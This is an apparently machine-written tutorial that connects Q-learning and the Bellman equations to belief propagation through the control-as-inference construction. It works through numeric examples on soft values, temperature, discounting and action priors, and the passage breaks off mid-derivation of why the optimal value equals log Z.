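# Q-learning as message passing: soft value functions, backward messages and belief propagation on trees

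## Decision problems, value functions and belief propagation

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. Q-learning, one of its best-known algorithms, estimates how much reward will follow each possible action in each situation. Belief propagation, an algorithm from probabilistic modelling, computes the probability of an unknown quantity given what is known about related ones. It does this by passing small tables of numbers, called messages, along the links of a network.

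Q-learning and belief propagation share a recursion. If one writes a decision problem as a probabilistic model in a certain way, the logarithms of the model's backward messages are a softened version of the values that Q-learning estimates. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) lists earlier versions of this idea under names such as Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

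### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice using states, actions, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward with mean $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Richard Bellman developed the theory in the 1950s. In *A Markovian decision process* (1957), he worked on the problem of when to replace industrial equipment.

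Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) describes the owner of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one mining machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or wrecks the machine for good. Suppose each mine holds 100 kg of gold and the machine can be used at most twice. In Anaconda the machine survives with probability 0.5 and extracts 60% of the gold; in Bonanza it survives with probability 0.9 and extracts 30%. The state is the gold left in each mine, the condition of the machine and the number of uses left. The action is the choice of mine, and the reward is the gold extracted.

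A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Problems that are sure to end, such as the mining problem, don't need a discount ($\gamma = 1$). Levine points out that discounting amounts to adding a probability $1-\gamma$, at every step, of moving to a state where nothing further happens, like the wrecked machine.

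Two functions measure how good a policy $\pi$ is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the two satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

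Bellman derived equations of this kind from what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones from the state it led to. His recursion optimizes one decision at a time, which avoids listing every policy and comparing their returns, an approach he dismissed as impractical beyond a moderate number of stages.

In the mining problem, Anaconda has the higher immediate expected yield, 30 kg against 27 kg for Bonanza. To find the Q-values, we work backward from the last move. If the owner starts in Anaconda and the machine survives, Anaconda holds 40 kg and Bonanza 100 kg, and the best last move is Bonanza, worth 27 kg. The Q-value of Anaconda is therefore $30 + 0.5 \times 27 = 43.5$. If the owner starts in Bonanza and the machine survives, Anaconda holds 100 kg and Bonanza 70 kg, and the best last move is Anaconda, worth 30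 kg. The Q-value of Bonanza is therefore $27 + 0.9 \times 30 = 54$. Starting in Bonanza is better because the machine is more likely to survive for the second move.

A Bellman backup recomputes a value in this way, from the reward and the values of the states that follow. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the optimal value functions are the only solutions of the optimality equation, and repeated backups converge to them. The equation is often called "hard" because it takes a plain maximum over actions, unlike the soft version that belief propagation produces.

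### Q-learning with a table

A backup needs the transition probabilities and mean rewards, and a learner often has neither. Q-learning does without them. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, as Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, records on its page about his work. The learner keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it changes a single entry:

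$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\bigr],$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves toward the target in square brackets. The target itself contains another entry of the table, and the name for training one estimate toward another in this way is bootstrapping.

Suppose the table gives 40 for opening in Bonanza and already has the right value, 30, for the best last move afterwards. Let $\eta$ be 0.1. If the machine survives, the target is $30 + 30 = 60$ and the entry rises to 42. If the machine breaks, the target is 0 and the entry falls to 36. The machine survives with probability 0.9, so the average target is 54, which matches the exact answer from the previous calculation. The learner approaches this value without estimating the survival probability.

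Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. The theorem requires that rewards be bounded, that every action be tried infinitely often in every state, and that the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for successive tries of the same action in the same state satisfy the last condition.

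Their proof turns the learner's experience into a card game. Each card records one observed step, and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial table at the bottom. To take action $a$ in state $s$, a player searches down the deck for a card recording that pair and flips a coin whose chance of heads is that step's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and carries on with the cards below. On tails, the search continues downward. This game is an MDP whose optimal values are exactly the entries of the learner's table. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real process, so the table approaches the real optimal values.

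The guarantee applies only when Q-values are stored in a table. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, which include neural networks. Even with a table, sampled updates have slower guaranteed convergence than exact dynamic programming, which updates every state in each sweep and converges at a geometric rate (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). In Rawat's simulations, the exact method generally performs as well or better wherever it is feasible.

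### Factor graphs and messages

A factor graph is a drawing of a probability distribution. It has one node for each variable and one for each factor, a non-negative function of a few of the variables, and a line joins each factor to the variables it depends on. The distribution is the product of the factors, divided by a constant:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j \phi_j(\mathbf{x}_j).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the variables connected to factor $\phi_j$, and the constant $Z$, the partition function, is the sum of the product of factors over all outcomes. The usual task is to find a marginal, the probability distribution of a single variable. The naive method sums over every combination of the other variables, which for 100 binary variables means $2^{99}$ terms for each value.

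Belief propagation, also called the sum-product algorithm, breaks this sum into local pieces. Nabarro, van der Wilk and Davison (2024), in *Learning in Deep Factor Graphs with Gaussian Belief Propagation*, give the two rules in their standard form. The message from a variable $x$ to a factor $f$ is the product of the messages reaching $x$ from its other factors. The message from a factor to a variable multiplies the factor by the messages from its other variables and then sums those variables out:

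$$m_{x\to f}(x) = \prod_{g \neq f} m_{g\to x}(x), \qquad m_{f\to x}(x) = \sum_{y,z,\dots} f(x,y,z,\dots)\; m_{y\to f}(y)\, m_{z\to f}(z)\cdots$$

A variable connected to only one factor sends it the message 1. The marginal of $x$ is the product of all the messages that reach it, divided by $Z$.

Three yes/no variables are enough to see the rules at work. Let a factor $f$ join $x$ to $y$ and a factor $g$ join $x$ to $z$, with these weights:

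| | $f$, $y=0$ | $f$, $y=1$ | $g$, $z=0$ | $g$, $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x=1$ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Summing out $y$ gives the message (6, 8) from $f$ to $x$, where the first number is for $x=0$. Summing out $z$ gives (3, 3) from $g$. Their product is (18, 24), so $Z$ is 42 and $x$ equals 1 with probability 24/42, or about 0.57. For the marginal of $y$, the message from $x$ back to $f$ contains only the message from $g$, (3, 3). Multiplying it by $f$ and summing out $x$ gives (27, 15) at $y$, which also adds up to 42.

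The method is exact here because the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops. Cutting any link splits a tree into two pieces, and the message across that link is the product of the far piece's factors, summed over all the variables in the far piece. This is true at the leaves, and it stays true at each step inward because multiplication distributes over addition and no factor can reach a node by two routes. So one can pick any node as the root and compute messages from the leaves inward, then from the root back out. Each link has then carried one message each way, and every marginal is available. For a chain of 100 yes/no variables, an inward pass uses 99 tables of four numbers.

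Judea Pearl devised this scheme for trees in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982). He wanted to prevent a feedback loop in which a stronger belief in a hypothesis raises the expectation of certain evidence, which then seems to support the hypothesis further, and so on without end. He therefore kept two quantities separate at each node, the support from the data below it and the expectation from everything above it, and removed a node's own contribution from whatever comes back to it. The support from below is the probability of those data given the state of the node. The backward messages of a decision problem have the same form, with a run of "good" steps in place of the data.

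Loeliger's *An Introduction to Factor Graphs* notes that messages can be rescaled freely when only the marginals are needed, and that rescaling is often necessary to keep the numbers within a computer's range. But the scale factors have to be kept when computing the total itself, such as the probability of all the observations. This matters for decision problems because a soft value function is the logarithm of a total.

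### What loops cost

When the graph has a loop, belief propagation can count the same information twice. Take two binary variables $x$ and $y$ joined by two identical factors, each with weight 2 when the variables agree and 1 when they differ. A third factor gives $x=1$ twice the weight of $x=0$. The true probability that $x=1$ is 2/3, because summing the two joint factors over $y$ gives the same total for either value of $x$. Belief propagation, run until its messages stop changing, gives about 0.70, because the preference for $x=1$ returns to $x$ through $y$ and is counted again.

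Nabarro and colleagues note that on graphs with loops, belief propagation has no general guarantee of giving the right marginals, or even of converging, though it has done very well in decoding error-correcting codes. In small cases one can often remove the loop. In this example, multiplying the two identical factors into one, with weights 4 and 1, turns the graph into a tree, and the answer is exactly 2/3.

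### Sums, maxima and log-sum-exp

Loeliger also describes max-product, which replaces the sum in sum-product with a maximum and finds the weight of the best single configuration. With the table above, the messages to $x$ become (5, 4) and (2, 2), and their product is (10, 8). The best configuration therefore has $x=0$, even though $x=1$ is more probable, because the weight for $x=1$ is larger in total but spread over more configurations.

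One recursion serves both purposes because multiplication by a non-negative number distributes over a maximum, $a\max(b,c)=\max(ab,ac)$, just as it does over a sum. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so max-product adds the terms along each branch and takes the largest total. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this is the undiscounted Bellman equation, $V(s)=\max_a[r(s,a)+V(s')]$, with $e^{r}$ as the factor for each step. Chance outcomes are harder because the Bellman equation averages over them as well as maximising over actions.

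Sum-product in logarithms replaces the maximum by log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. A temperature $\alpha$ controls how closely it follows the maximum:

$$\alpha \log \sum_i e^{x_i/\alpha}.$$

| Numbers | Maximum | Log-sum-exp, $\alpha=1$ | Log-sum-exp, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2.313 | 2.000 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2.693 | 2.069 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3.408 | 3.000 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 30 | 30.000 | 30.000 |

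Log-sum-exp is never below the maximum, and with $n$ numbers it exceeds the maximum by at most $\alpha\log n$, with equality when the numbers are all equal. Two equally good options therefore have a soft value $\alpha\log 2$ higher than one alone. The excess is negligible when the gaps between the numbers are large compared with the temperature $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, log-sum-exp becomes the maximum, and sum-product becomes max-product.

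### Two senses of "tree"

The word "tree" has two meanings in this subject. In belief propagation, it means that the factor graph has no loops. In a tree-structured MDP, it means that exactly one path through the state space leads from the start to each state.

Any MDP with a fixed number of steps can be represented as a tree in the first sense. Each step has one variable for the state and one for the action, with a factor for the reward and a factor for the transition. The two factors share a state and an action, which creates a small loop like the one above. Multiplying them into a single factor removes the loop and leaves a chain through time, with each action attached to it.

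The second sense is much more demanding. The mining problem fails it because, if the machine survives both digs, digging Anaconda then Bonanza leaves the same amounts as digging Bonanza then Anaconda, with 40 kg in one mine and 70 kg in the other. Building a word by adding letters only at the end satisfies it, since "cat" can only come from "ca". If letters can also be added at the front, it fails, because "cat" can then also come from "at". Backward messages are exact on the time chain whether or not paths merge. Merging matters when the aim is to give each final outcome a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, however many paths lead to it.

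## Turning rewards into probabilities and computing the backward messages

The exponential function turns the sums of rewards used in decision-making into the products of probabilities used in belief propagation, since $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$. Levine uses it to build a model in which good behaviour counts as an observation. Choosing an action then becomes inferring what the agent probably did, given that everything went well.

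### Rewards as evidence

The model starts from the chain of states and actions through time. Each step $t$ gains an optimality variable $O_t$, which takes the value 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no"). The chance of a "yes" depends on that step's reward and on the temperature $\alpha$:

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=e^{r(s_t,a_t)/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=1$, the probability of "yes" is 1 for a reward of 0, about 0.5 for a reward of −0.7, and less than 0.01 for a reward of −5.

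Nobody ever sees these variables. One supposes that all of them came out "yes" and asks which trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, are then likely. For $T$ steps the answer is

$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Bigl[p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr).$$

The part in brackets is the probability that the environment produces these states when the agent takes these actions. If the start state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, it equals 1 for every possible trajectory, so the relative probabilities of trajectories depend only on their total rewards. A trajectory that earns $\alpha$ more than another is then $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

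Rawat calls the exponential form a modelling assumption, which researchers chose because the resulting distribution matches maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) read the formula in the other direction, treating a reward as the log-probability that some event happens. They mention a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt and can get more reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. A designer who instead specifies the probability that the room is clean at least has a definite quantity to estimate.

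### The backward recursion

The model also needs an action prior $p(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action before any evidence comes in. The usual choice is uniform, $1/|A|$ for each of $|A|$ actions. The prior describes someone acting at random and is distinct from the policy, which the inference produces.

There are two backward messages. One depends on the state and the action, the other on the state alone:

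$$\beta_t(s,a)=p(O_{t:T}=1\mid s_t=s,a_t=a),\qquad \beta_t(s)=p(O_{t:T}=1\mid s_t=s).$$

At the last step only one optimality variable remains, so $\beta_T(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}$. Averaging over the prior turns a state-action message into a state message:

$$\beta_t(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a).$$

To move back one step, suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It needs a "yes" now, with probability $e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}$, and then a "yes" at every later step. The probability of those later ones depends only on the state where the agent lands, and $\beta_{t+1}$ already holds it. So

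$$\beta_t(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s').$$

Applying the two formulas at each step, back to the first, gives every message. This is the inward pass of belief propagation with the first state as the root. The messages are what Pearl called the support from below, with a series of "yes" results in place of his data.

Bayes' rule then gives the policy. The optimality variables before step $t$ drop out, because once the current state is known they add no information about the current action:

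$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=p(a_t=a\mid s_t=s,O_{t:T}=1)=\frac{p(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a)}{\beta_t(s)}.$$

With a uniform prior, the probability of an action is proportional to its message, so most authors leave the prior out and add the action messages in a state instead of averaging them. Both versions appear below, as "averaged" and "summed" messages.

### Four end points

An agent first goes left or right and then up or down. The first move earns nothing, the second earns the reward in the table, and $\alpha$ is 1.

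| First move | Second move | Reward | Exponentiated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | up | −0.511 | 0.6 |
| left | down | −1.609 | 0.2 |
| right | up | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| right | down | −0.693 | 0.5 |

The last column holds the messages for the second move. Adding them gives 0.8 after left and 1.0 after right. The first move has reward 0 and a certain outcome, so the messages for the two first moves are also 0.8 and 1.0, and the root message is their sum, 1.8. Averaging under a uniform prior instead of adding gives 0.4 after left, 0.5 after right and 0.45 at the root. The averaged root message is the summed one divided by 4, the number of action sequences. It is the probability that an agent who picks both moves by tossing a coin gets "yes" at every step.

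In 1,000 such coin-tossing episodes, with 250 ending at each of the four points, the average numbers of "yes" results are 150, 50, 125 and 125, or 450 in all. Of those 450 successful episodes, 250 began by going right, so the soft policy goes right with probability $250/450=1.0/1.8\approx 0.556$. After going left, it goes up with probability $0.6/0.8=0.75$. After going right, it goes up or down with equal probability.

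Maximizing total reward means going left first, because the best end point (0.6) is there. The soft policy is more likely to go right first, because the right-hand branch has more total weight. Under the same distribution, left-then-up is still the most probable single trajectory, at $0.6/1.8=0.333$, so max-product belief propagation would choose left.

The timing of the rewards makes no difference at the root. Suppose going right gives an immediate reward of −0.693 and both moves after it give a reward of 0. The state reached by going right now has a summed message of 2 instead of 1, but the factor of 0.5 from the immediate reward brings the message for going right back to 1.0.

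### Taking logarithms

The soft Q-function is the temperature times the logarithm of the state-action message, and the soft value function is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values in a state. In terms of summed messages,

$$Q_t(s,a)=\alpha\log\beta_t(s,a),\qquad V_t(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s))/\alpha}.$$

When action $a$ leads with certainty to state $s'$, the product in the recursion becomes a sum:

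$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s').$$

This is the undiscounted Bellman equation with log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. (When transitions are random, the logarithm gives $\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V/\alpha}]$ in place of the expected value, which overrates lucky outcomes.)

In the example, the soft Q-value is $\log 0.8=-0.223$ for left and $\log 1.0=0$ for right, and the soft value of the root is $\log 1.8=0.588$. No end point has a positive reward, so a positive value may look like a mistake. The excess is entropy. For deterministic transitions, Levine shows that the inferred policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its choices. His argument compares the trajectory distribution $q$ of an arbitrary policy with the distribution $p$ conditioned on "yes" at every step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they are the same. With a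 fixed start and the temperature written in, the comparison comes down to

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]+\alpha H(q)=V_1(s_1)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the trajectories. Every policy falls short of the root's soft value by $\alpha$ times its divergence from $p$, and the soft policy attains it.

The soft policy has an expected reward of −0.734 and an entropy of 1.322, for a total of 0.588. Always going left and up has a higher expected reward, −0.511, but no entropy, so its total is also −0.511. Tossing a coin at each move has the highest possible entropy, 1.386, but an expected reward of −0.877, for a total of 0.510.

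Logarithms also protect the computation. A trajectory of fifteen steps that each cost 50 has a weight of $e^{-750}$ at $\alpha=1$, which a computer's standard double-precision numbers round to zero. Once a message is zero, the actions leading there all look equally hopeless. In logarithms the same trajectory is just −750. To compute the log-sum-exp safely, one first takes out the largest of the numbers, $m$:

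$$\alpha\log\sum_i e^{x_i/\alpha}=m+\alpha\log\sum_i e^{(x_i-m)/\alpha}.$$

No term in the second sum exceeds 1, and the largest equals 1.

There is a reason to stay with the raw messages too, which is that their recursion is linear. Taking logarithms gives up that convenience. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, found a class of problems in which the same thing happens to the Bellman equation itself. His controller picks the probabilities of the next states directly. It pays a cost $q(x)$ for being in state $x$, plus the KL divergence between the probabilities it picks and those of the uncontrolled system. He minimised the total cost $v$ analytically and showed that $z=e^{-v}$ obeys

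$$z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x'),$$

with $p$ the uncontrolled transition probabilities. A search over controls at every state has become a system of linear equations. The four-end-point example belongs to this class if the coin-tossing agent plays the part of the uncontrolled system. Its optimal cost from the root is $-\log 0.45=0.799$, which is 0.734 in expected penalties and 0.064 for departing from the coin tosses, up to rounding.

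### What the temperature does

The same rewards give different policies at different temperatures. In the example, an end point with exponentiated reward $w$ at $\alpha=1$ has weight $w^{1/\alpha}$ at temperature $\alpha$, so the agent prefers right when

$$2\times 0.5^{1/\alpha}>0.6^{1/\alpha}+0.2^{1/\alpha}.$$

The two sides are equal near $\alpha=0.27$. Above that the policy leans right, and below it the policy leans left.

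| $\alpha$ | Probability of right | Root value, summed | Root value, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.509 | 12.995 | −0.868 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.588 | −0.799 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | −0.053 | −0.746 |
| 0.27 | 0.500 | −0.319 | −0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.244 | −0.483 | −0.621 |
| toward 0 | toward 0 | −0.511 | −0.511 |

The last two columns come from the summed and the averaged root message, which differ by $\alpha\log 4$. The averaged version is easier to interpret. It approaches −0.877, the average reward of an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random, at very high temperatures, and −0.511, the best available reward, at very low ones. The summed version grows without limit as the temperature rises, and at $\alpha=10$ it depends very little on reward.

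The probability of going right is near one half at high temperatures, because all the end points have nearly equal weight. As the temperature falls, it rises a little and then collapses. So one can't infer an agent's preference at one temperature from its policy at another.

Levine notes that an explicit temperature $\alpha$ adds no generality, because one can always multiply the reward by $1/\alpha$ instead. The soft policy therefore depends on the units of the reward. Measuring the gold in Bellman's mining problem in grams instead of kilograms multiplies every reward by 1,000, which makes the soft policy favour the best actions as strongly as if $\alpha$ had been divided by 1,000. An ordinary maximising policy would not change.

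Todorov used this dependence to find shortest paths. He took a random walk on a graph as the uncontrolled system and assigned a cost $\rho$ to each step spent away from the destination. As $\rho$ grows, the optimal cost divided by $\rho$ approaches the length of the shortest path. On a small grid with obstacles, $\rho=50$ gave the exact lengths after rounding down. At $\rho=1$ the values were too large but nearly proportional to the correct ones ($R^2=0.997$). He warned that if $\rho$ is too large, $e^{-\rho}$ can become numerically indistinguishable from zero.

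### Rewards above zero

The definition of the optimality variable fails when a reward is positive, because $e^{r/\alpha}$ then exceeds 1 and the probability of a "no" would be negative. One remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward. Levine and Rawat both present this shift as harmless. It is harmless in Levine's setting, where every trajectory has the same number of steps, because it subtracts the same total from each trajectory. Fu and colleagues make this condition explicit, stating that a constant offset can't change the optimal policy when the horizon is fixed.

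Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the policy when episodes differ in length. Suppose each step earns 1 and an agent chooses between an episode of one step and an episode of two, with no other decisions to make. At $\alpha=1$ the weights are $e$ and $e^2$, so the agent picks the longer episode with probability 0.73. If we subtract 1 from each reward, both totals are 0 and the agent picks each episode with probability 0.5.

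The other remedy is to replace the probability for each state and action with an unnormalised factor $e^{r/\alpha}$, which can be any positive number. The inference is unchanged, since the policy depends only on ratios of messages. The messages are then total weights, like the 1.8 at the root of the example, rather than probabilities. The optimality variables also become unnecessary, because a factor graph with these factors has the same distribution over trajectories. The unnormalised factor is the safer choice when episodes can end at different times.

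### Discounts as a chance of ending

Treating a discount as a probability $1-\gamma$ of moving to a terminal state, where nothing further happens, makes transitions random even if the original problem was deterministic. This changes the messages. Suppose the example with averaged messages has a discount of 0.9 between the two moves. The terminal state has reward 0 from then on, so its message is 1, and the message for going left is $0.9\times 0.4+0.1\times 1=0.46$. The discounted Bellman backup instead multiplies the value after left, $\log 0.4=-0.916$, by 0.9 to get −0.825, which corresponds to a message of 0.438.

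The two results differ because belief propagation averages exponentials over the two outcomes, while the Bellman equation averages values. Levine's soft Bellman backup and the discounted recursion of Fu and colleagues both multiply the next value by $\gamma$, so running plain belief propagation on a model with the added terminal state will not reproduce them.

The discount raises the value of going left in both methods. With non-positive rewards, the terminal state is the best state, and the discount adds a chance of ending early and so avoiding a penalty.

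### The dropped action prior

Leaving out the uniform prior multiplies a message by $|A|$ for each remaining step. If all episodes have the same length and every state has the same number of actions, all messages at a given step grow by the same factor, which cancels in the policy. Otherwise the omission changes the policy.

Consider an agent that can stop now for a reward of −0.5 or take one more step, where it has two actions worth −1 each. Let $\alpha$ be 1.

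| | Stop now | Continue | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior dropped | 0.607 | 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736 | 0.452 |
| Uniform prior kept | 0.607 | (0.368 + 0.368)/2 = 0.368 | 0.623 |

Dropping the prior reverses the choice. Having two options adds $\log 2=0.693$ to the value of the second decision, which raises it from −1 to −0.307, above the −0.5 for stopping.

The same thing happens within episodes of equal length if the states have different numbers of actions. If we add a third move after right to the four-end-point example, with exponentiated reward 0.5, the summed message for going right rises from 1.0 to 1.5, while the averaged one stays at 0.5. Even listing the same action twice under two names raises the summed message.

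The correct version depends on the purpose. The sum is right if each final outcome should have a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, provided only one path leads to each outcome. The three outcomes of the stopping problem then have weights 0.607, 0.368 and 0.368, and the agent should stop 45% of the time. The sum is also right if the goal is to maximise reward plus entropy. If the extra options exist only because of how someone wrote down the problem, the prior should stay.

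One can keep the prior and still use the summed recursion by moving it into the reward. Replacing $r(s,a)$ by $r(s,a)+\alpha\log p(a|s)$ has exactly the effect of the prior, whether or not it is uniform. In the stopping problem the two later rewards become −1.693, their exponentials add up to 0.368, and the original answer returns. (Fu and colleagues print this correction, which they write relative to a uniform prior, with the sign of $\log p(a|s)$ reversed; by Bayes' rule an action with a higher prior must gain weight.)

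### Other ways to state the evidence

Demanding a "yes" at every step is only one possible condition. Fu and colleagues derive messages for two more: that the event happens at one chosen time, and that it happens at least once. For the last condition the recursion is

$$\beta_t(s,a)=p_t+(1-p_t)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the event at this step. The event either happens now or has to happen later. With three steps and a probability of one half at each, "every time" has probability 0.125 and "at least once" has 0.875. Fu and colleagues think the second condition suits many goals better, since someone who wants an agent to reach a place may not care when it arrives or whether it stays. The discount changes too. The state that ends the episode now has message 0 instead of 1, because an event that has not yet happened never will.

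*Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) turns rewards into probabilities without an exponential. It replaces the decision problem with a mixture of problems of every length $T$, weighted by $P(T)=\gamma^T(1-\gamma)$. Each problem has a single yes/no reward at its last step, and the probability of a "yes" is proportional to the ordinary reward. Over the whole mixture, the probability of a "yes" is proportional to the expected discounted return. The backward messages, averaged over lengths, are therefore proportional to the ordinary value function of the starting policy, with no logarithm or entropy term.

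One pass of inference is no longer enough to find the policy. Toussaint and colleagues compute the messages for the current policy, replace the policy with the resulting distribution over actions, and repeat. If we take 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 as the rewards themselves and start from coin tosses, after the first update the agent goes right with probability 0.556, which is the soft policy at $\alpha=1$. The agent also now goes up with probability 0.75 after left, which raises the value of left to 0.5, the same as right. Further updates make left more valuable. After the fourth, the agent goes right with probability 0.488, and that probability falls toward zero with more updates. If each update instead picks the action with the largest message, the agent goes right after the first update and left after the second. Toussaint and colleagues show that, in a plain MDP, this greedy version is the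 same as policy iteration, the classical method that evaluates a policy exactly and then improves it.

### Where the construction came from

The earliest precursor of this construction is in Rudolf Kalman's paper introducing the Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden moving state from noisy measurements. He noticed that the filter's equations mirror those of optimal control for linear systems with quadratic costs. This correspondence proved hard to extend for decades. Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), explained that Kalman had paired the cost matrix with the filter's covariance, whereas an exponential link between cost and probability pairs it with the inverse covariance. Todorov's revised version covers nonlinear systems, and for discrete ones it uses binary measurements with probability $e^{-q(x)}$, which play the same role as optimality variables.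 Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, had already treated actions as hidden variables and inferred them from the condition that the agent reaches a goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint and colleagues objected that this fixes the length of the episode arbitrarily and does not maximise expected reward. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), work by Kappen and colleagues made it possible to handle random dynamics by approximating the distribution over states and controls with a simpler one. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, wanted to predict human behaviour from a few examples and used the unnormalised factors directly. Levine's tutorial put these approaches into one notation. More recently, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality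 variables and treats the policy itself as the unknown, with its expected return as an unnormalised log-probability.

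## Solving a tree of decisions in one sweep from the leaves

Optimality variables turn a decision problem into a probability distribution. Conversely, any distribution over a finite set of variables gives a decision problem whose best soft policy samples from that distribution. Solving the same small problem by the soft Bellman recursion and by belief propagation gives numbers that agree entry by entry. The two methods differ only in how often they repeat the same sum.

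### From a distribution to a tree of decisions

Buesing, Heess and Weber (2019), in *Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, start from a factor graph over $N$ variables with $K$ possible values each. They write each factor as $e^{\psi_m}$, so a complete assignment $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ has the weight

$$w(x)=\exp\sum_m \psi_m(x),\qquad p(x)=\frac{w(x)}{Z}.$$

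Now put the variables in some fixed order and choose their values one at a time. The state is the prefix $x_{\le n}=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of values chosen so far, the action is the next value, and the transition appends it to the prefix. The reward for choosing $x_n$ is the sum of all the $\psi_m$ that have $x_n$ as their last variable:

$$R_n(x_{\le n})=\sum_{m:\ \text{last variable of }\psi_m\text{ is }x_n}\psi_m(x_{\le n}).$$

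A factor that joins $x_2$ and $x_5$ gives its reward at step 5, when both variables first have values. A factor that depends on every variable gives its reward only at the end. Each factor gives its reward exactly once, so the rewards of an episode add up to $\log w(x)$. Weber, Heess and colleagues had already used this reward rule in *Reinforced Variational Inference* to treat approximate inference as reinforcement learning.

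Every nonempty prefix has a single parent, the same prefix without its last value, so the MDP is a tree and exactly one path leads to each complete assignment. A policy gives the probability of each next value after each prefix, and multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of the assignment at its end. Any distribution over assignments also factors into such conditional probabilities, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing a distribution.

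The temperature is 1 here. Factors can be larger than 1, so rewards can be positive and messages are total weights, as in the unnormalised version of the previous construction. Every episode has $N$ steps with $K$ options each, so the missing action prior does not matter.

Take three yes/no variables in a chain, $x_1 - x_2 - x_3$, with the same factor $f$ between neighbours:

| | Right neighbour 0 | Right neighbour 1 |
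|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Left neighbour 1 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing $x_1$ pays nothing, because no factor depends on $x_1$ alone. Choosing $x_2$ pays $\log f(x_1,x_2)$ and choosing $x_3$ pays $\log f(x_2,x_3)$. The tree has eight leaves:

| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The weights add up to $Z=25$, so the assignment 000 has probability 0.36.

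### Why the best value is log Z

The value of a policy $\pi$ in this problem is its expected reward plus entropy. Since entropy is the average of $-\log\pi$, each step contributes its reward minus the log-probability of the chosen value. Along a path the rewards add up to $\log w(x)$ and the log-probabilities to $\log \pi(x)$, so

$$V^\pi=\sum_x \pi(x)\bigl[\log w(x)-\log\pi(x)\bigr].$$

Substituting $w(x)=Z\,p(x)$ moves $\log Z$ out of the sum:

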